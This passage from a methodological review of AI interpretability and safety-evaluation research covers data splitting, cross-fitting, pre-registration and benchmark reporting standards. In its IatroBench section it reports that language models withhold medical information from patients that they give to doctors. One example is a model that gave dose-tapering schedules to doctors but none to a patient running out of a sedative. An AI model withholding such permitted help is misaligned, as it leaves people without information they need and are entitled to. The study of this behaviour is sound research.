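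In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed, but they also exaggerated minor issues and sometimes misunderstood the conventions of a subfield. Their comments overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did, so agreement among several AI reviewers is weaker confirmation than it seems.

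Experts can disagree about whether something is a flaw. The people who checked the pairs for Ebadian and colleagues rejected or doubted 44 of the 210 planted flaws. In most of these cases, they agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem only under assumptions the design didn't state.

When serious circularity is uncommon, even a fairly low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the papers a reviewer flags are sound. Suppose 10 of every 100 submissions depend on a circular result, and a reviewer catches 70% of these but wrongly accuses 10% of the sound papers. She will flag 7 circular papers and 9 sound ones. She should therefore ask for the null result before she recommends rejection, since researchers whose paper is sound can usually supply it.

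## Study designs and review rules that prevent circularity

Researchers can prevent many of these faults by deciding in advance which data will guide each choice and which will test the outcome. A reviewer can ask for missing results only after the researchers have made those choices.

### Splitting the data three ways

The basic design divides the examples into discovery, tuning and test sets. Researchers fit directions and form hypotheses on the discovery set, choose the layer, threshold and steering strength on the tuning set, and use the test set once, to compute the number they report. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), which forecasts the effects of steering from a model's internal signals, fits its directions on one set of statements and evaluates them on others. When it repeats the experiment on three more models, it fixes the scales on 100 records and tests on 500 different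 ones. It sets some thresholds on the test records, but it bases them on the effects of random directions, so they serve as a null model rather than as tuning.

Splitting is expensive when data are scarce. Suppose a researcher has 60 examples of each of two classes, whose true means are δ = 2 standard deviations apart in a space with d = 100 effective dimensions. She uses the difference between the sample means as her direction. With n examples per class, noise adds about 2d/n to its squared length, and on new examples the direction separates the classes by about

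δ²/√(δ² + 2d/n)

standard deviations. If she fits on all 60 examples per class, the expected AUROC on new data is 0.85, but she has nothing left to test on. If she fits on a third of them, it falls to 0.78. The test set also has only 20 examples per class, so an uninformative score would have an AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.092, compared with 0.053 for 60 per class. An observed AUROC of 0.65 would be clearly above chance with 60 per class but not with 20.

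### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting recovers most of this loss by letting every example serve in both fitting and testing, but never for the same probe:

1. Divide the examples into five folds, keeping related ones together, such as the true and false versions of a sentence.
2. Set one fold aside.
3. Make every choice that depends on data, including the layer, using only the other four folds. Then fit the probe on all four.
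4. Score the fold that was set aside, without changing anything.
5. Repeat until each fold has been set aside once.
6. Calculate the AUROC within each fold and average the five values.

In the example, each probe now trains on 48 examples per class and should reach an AUROC of about 0.84, and all 120 examples are used for testing. The AUROC has to be calculated separately for each fold because the five probes produce scores on different scales.

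The five results aren't independent, since any two probes share most of their training data. An error bar that assumes independence will usually be too narrow, so it is safer to repeat the whole procedure on shuffled labels. Cross-fitting also tests the recipe for finding a direction rather than any one direction, because the five probes may use different directions and even different layers. A researcher who wants to deploy one direction needs fresh data to test it. She is also double dipping again if she tries 20 recipes and reports the best cross-fitted score.

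### Labels and scorers that can disagree

No way of splitting the data can separate two properties that have the same label on every example, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. Researchers have to include training examples on which the labels differ. For a probe of lying, they need true and false answers under both honest and deceptive instructions, ideally in equal numbers. If the two labels agree on 90% of 400 examples, only 40 examples can be used to distinguish the properties, compared with 200 when the four groups are equal in size.

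Each additional rival property, such as whether the answer is polite, doubles the number of groups. Four yes-or-no properties give 16 groups, but researchers can use just the eight with an even number of "yes" labels, and every pair of properties will still be balanced. Some groups may be hard to fill, because a well-behaved model may never lie when told to be honest. Researchers can insert false answers, but the probe is then trained on text that the model did not generate.

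A second judge model from the same developer may not be an independent check on the first one's scores. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models withhold from patients medical information that they give to doctors. Several judge models used the same rubric to score the harm from missing information on a scale from 0 to 4. Judges from Google gave the lowest scores, a judge from Anthropic gave the highest, and one from OpenAI gave scores in between. The two Google judges agreed well (kappa 0.71), while the main Google judge and the Anthropic judge agreed poorly (0.20). Adding a second judge from the same developer would therefore have made the scores look more reliable than they were.

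### Freezing the choices and opening the test once

A split works only if nobody changes the earlier choices after seeing the test result. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), an interpretability study of sign errors in mathematics, froze its choices separately for each of five models. Before any test result existed for a model, the researchers saved the plan, the test data and the chosen layers in a dated record of their code. The plan contained six predictions, with a numerical pass mark for each one they meant to confirm. They used what they learned from the earlier models to set pass marks for the later ones, so the later tests are not fully independent of the earlier results.

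In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a paper on networks that model fluids, software blocked access to the test data in two of the three studies unless the study's plan was on record and unmodified. A frozen script opened each test set exactly once. The researchers made and reported one amendment, seven minutes after recording the first plan. By then they had done two very short training runs but had not evaluated anything.

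A numerical pass mark also stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim to fit the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits its pass marks with three of its most useful findings, because a clear failure forced the researchers to look for the reason. One finding was that, near the end of training, a popular shortcut for estimating the effect of swapping activations ran opposite to the measured effects. In the study of explanation scores, Chen decided in advance how to word the possible outcomes of one test and fixed decision rules for others. Chen therefore had to report one result as "not shown", with a warning that the scorer couldn't rank the explanations reliably at that sample size.

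### What pre-registration can fix when a rerun takes minutes

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before the results exist. In a drug trial, the registration date is strong evidence that nobody has seen the results, because the patients haven't been treated yet. But an analysis of activations may take only ten minutes, so a researcher could try 20 versions, register the one that worked and run it again. The dated plan would look the same as an honest one. If the data were pure noise and the versions independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one reached p < 0.05.

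*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives a digital fingerprint of the plan for its third study and the time, to the second, when the plan was frozen. The analysis stops if any of the registered scripts has changed. The paper acknowledges that the researchers kept this record themselves and that outsiders can't yet check it because the repository isn't public. It also acknowledges that the researchers wrote the plan after seeing the results of the first two studies, so they already knew which pattern to expect.

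Registering a prediction is more convincing when the researchers could not have run the test beforehand. They could register predictions about an unreleased model or about human ratings that nobody has collected yet. For existing data, a conference could keep the test labels private and return one score per submission.

Registering a plan in advance helps keep honest researchers from biasing their results through choices they make during a study. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) had machine-learning researchers use a short template for a prediction exercise, and reports that several might have produced biased estimates without it. This was an interview study with no comparison group, so it can't show how often that would have happened. Researchers disagree about whether registration suits the development of new methods, because they often can't know the best settings in advance.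 *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that they register the procedure for choosing the settings instead.

Preregistration guards against selection, but not against mathematical identities or ambiguous labels. The researcher with the honesty vector could preregister the prediction that her score will rise by exactly 10 and confirm it every time, because the result is true by construction. A useful plan therefore also specifies a null model and the result that would count against the claim.

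### IatroBench and its departures from plan

*IatroBench* shows that a public plan can help readers even when the researcher doesn't fully follow it. Gringras registered eight hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before the main data collection. The benchmark has 60 medical scenarios. Of these, 44 form 22 pairs, each presenting a similar case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one pair, the patient has ten days of a sedative left and no one to prescribe more. Claude Opus 4.6 included a schedule for reducing the dose in all five answers to the doctor, but in none of its answers to the patient.

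Six models produced 3,600 answers. Opus, which was also one of the models under test, provided the main scores. Gringras lists the differences between the plan and the study in a table, of which these are the most important:

| Item | Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Opus scores every new answer, and no pilot data are used | 785 scores, of which 540 came from a pilot |
| Whether each model omits important information | Scenario averages, without empty answers | Individual answers, with empty ones given the worst score |
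| Gap between patients and doctors | A test for each model | The same tests, plus one across models |
| Two kinds of omission | A statistical test | A description of the patterns |
| Check of Opus's scores | Revise the scoring prompt if agreement with physicians is below a kappa of 0.60 | Not run |

Some of these changes affected the conclusions. In the paper's analysis, all six models omitted important information, but only five passed the test under the registered analysis. In the added test across models, the average gap between patients and doctors was 0.38 points (p = 0.003), while the registered tests were significant for three of five models.

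The check that Gringras didn't run matters most, because the 0.38 depends on Opus's scores. Two physicians graded 100 answers, but Gringras compared their grades with those of the main Google judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Opus scored only seven of these answers. On those seven, Opus's average was 1.43 and the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to settle anything, and the physicians used Gemini's rubric, which caps the score at 1 if an answer offers the user any workable step. But the disagreement is large, and the registered check was meant to catch disagreements of this kind.

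The choice of judge also changes which models seem to withhold information. Opus's gap was 0.65 with Opus as the judge and 0.06 with Gemini, while Llama 4's rose from 0.38 to 0.83. The evidence for an average gap is stronger. The average was 0.22 with Gemini as the judge, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.36, although two other judges, with smaller samples, found gaps that could be zero.

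Without the registered plan, readers could not have known that a check was missing or that the first analysis had changed. The plan also made it harder to drop the failed prediction that models with more safety training would have larger gaps (the rank correlation was 0.10 across five models). It could not make the scenarios representative, because Gringras kept only those that had triggered cautious behaviour in at least four models during pilot rounds. Gringras therefore limits the results to cases of this kind.

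### How rarely benchmarks meet basic standards

Few researchers document their benchmarks well enough for readers to check for these faults. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% had a definition of what they were meant to measure, and 53.4% had some evidence that they measured it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, researchers took all the questions from easily available data, and for another 27.0% they took some of the questions from such data. Only 17.1% included any questions drawn at random from a defined set of possibilities.

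*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found similar gaps. Of these, 81% tested only for risks already known and defined, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 34% specified which risks they covered and which they left out. Nearly all (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justified the distinctions.

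The exact percentages are uncertain. When two of Bean's reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a kappa-like scale), and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Neither review counted how often researchers used test data to make choices, so there is still no figure equivalent to the 42% found in brain imaging.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%. The paper also reports that 40% of the sample covered worst-case or adversarial behaviour, but the sampling plan largely fixed this figure because four of the ten papers came from fields that study adversarial testing. Those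 four were the only ones that covered such behaviour.

### Four proposed remedies

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist with eight headings, which benchmark creators can publish as an appendix. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire with 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures, how its data are organized, who or what judges the answers, and how reliable it is. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post criticisms, replications and negative results after publication, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They point to two studies that gave conflicting accounts of how networks perform the same mathematical operation. A third study later showed that both were partly right. Navaie proposes a code of eight duties, including full reporting, independent verification and a running list of uncertainties.

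| Proposal | When it applies | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity checklist (Bean and colleagues) | While designing a benchmark | Convenient questions, missing statistics | Written for benchmarks, not for probes or steering |
| Factsheet (Bordes and colleagues) | When publishing an evaluation | Undisclosed judges and reused data | Describes choices without ruling any out |
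| Continuous reviewing (Lan and colleagues) | After publication | Faults that reviewers missed | Needs a platform with many active users |
| Code of duties (Navaie) | Throughout a project | Claims that nobody outside has tested | Expensive, with no evidence yet that it improves research |

The factsheet deals most directly with shared sources, since it records where the reference answers came from. Bordes and colleagues warn that answers written by a model can make an evaluation circular. A completed factsheet could show that the same model wrote the reference answers and judged the results.

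Navaie's demand for independent verification is the strongest protection against lucky searches, because another team is unlikely to have the same luck. It doesn't help when the result is an identity, because any team would reproduce it. Lan and colleagues' draft guidelines cover that case better, because they call for null baselines. Conferences could extend any of the other three by requiring authors to report what their method gives when the claim is false and which data they used for each choice.

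### What changed in other sciences

Other sciences have tried such rules for longer, and simply asking authors to fill in a checklist has had little effect. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the journal's usual process or to a request for a completed checklist. No manuscript in either group complied fully, but full compliance was a poor measure, because a paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of the 108 items would meet them all only 0.4% of the time. The results for separate parts of the checklist are more informative. Only the reporting of how the animals were kept improved, from 52.1% to 74.1%.

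Endorsing the same guidelines doesn't seem to be enough either. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found no significant difference in fully reported items between journals that endorsed them and journals that didn't. Completed checklists can also be inaccurate. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found three papers with completed checklists, and some of the answers didn't match what the papers reported. But it also cites evidence that reporting improved at ten Nature journals that made a checklist compulsory, so enforcement may make a difference.

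In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and the plan before the researchers collect data. The journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 Registered Reports were negative, against 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. The papers were not randomly assigned to formats, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. Still, the 96% success rate in ordinary articles is hard to explain without some selection of results.

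Most scientists expect parapsychological effects not to exist, so the field can serve as a rough null model. *Study preregistration* examined a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh and found significant results for 16% of registered hypotheses, compared with 46.6% of those in unregistered studies. If there were no effects and no flexibility in analysis, about 5% should have been significant, so registration seems to have removed much of that flexibility but not all of it.

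### Cost, box-ticking and exploration

The most practical objection is that independent replications, outside attempts to break a result and fresh human labels take time that a competitor may spend on new work. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences impose the same requirements on everyone, and that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. The requirements would also depend on the stakes. Early conceptual work would need only clear labels, a list of uncertainties and a disclosure of interests, while the full code would apply to claims used to justify deploying a system.

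To discourage researchers from filling in forms carelessly, Navaie proposes random audits of accepted papers and a lottery to choose which important claims another team must verify. Researchers couldn't predict whether anyone would check their forms. Voluntary rules may not spread far, since *The Uptake of Preregistration* found in 2026 that only 201 of 2,006 sports science papers were registered.

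Researchers also worry that formal rules could discourage exploration and stifle creativity. Lan and colleagues report this concern and reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and remain open to revision. Registered Reports provide some evidence on this point. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The raters saw only finished papers, so the study doesn't rule out an effect on which projects people start.

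Exploratory work can be published if it is labelled as exploratory. Registered Reports can include unplanned analyses added at the second stage. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), an interpretability study, labels each analysis as registered, unplanned but with a rule for reading the result written beforehand, exploratory, or pilot. One registered test found a gain of 6.4 points, below the pass mark of 8.25, and the paper reports the result as unclear.

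The label has to appear wherever the claim does, including the abstract. If researchers present a direction as a discovery in the abstract and mention only in an appendix that they found it by searching the test data, most readers will never learn that the result still needs to be tested.
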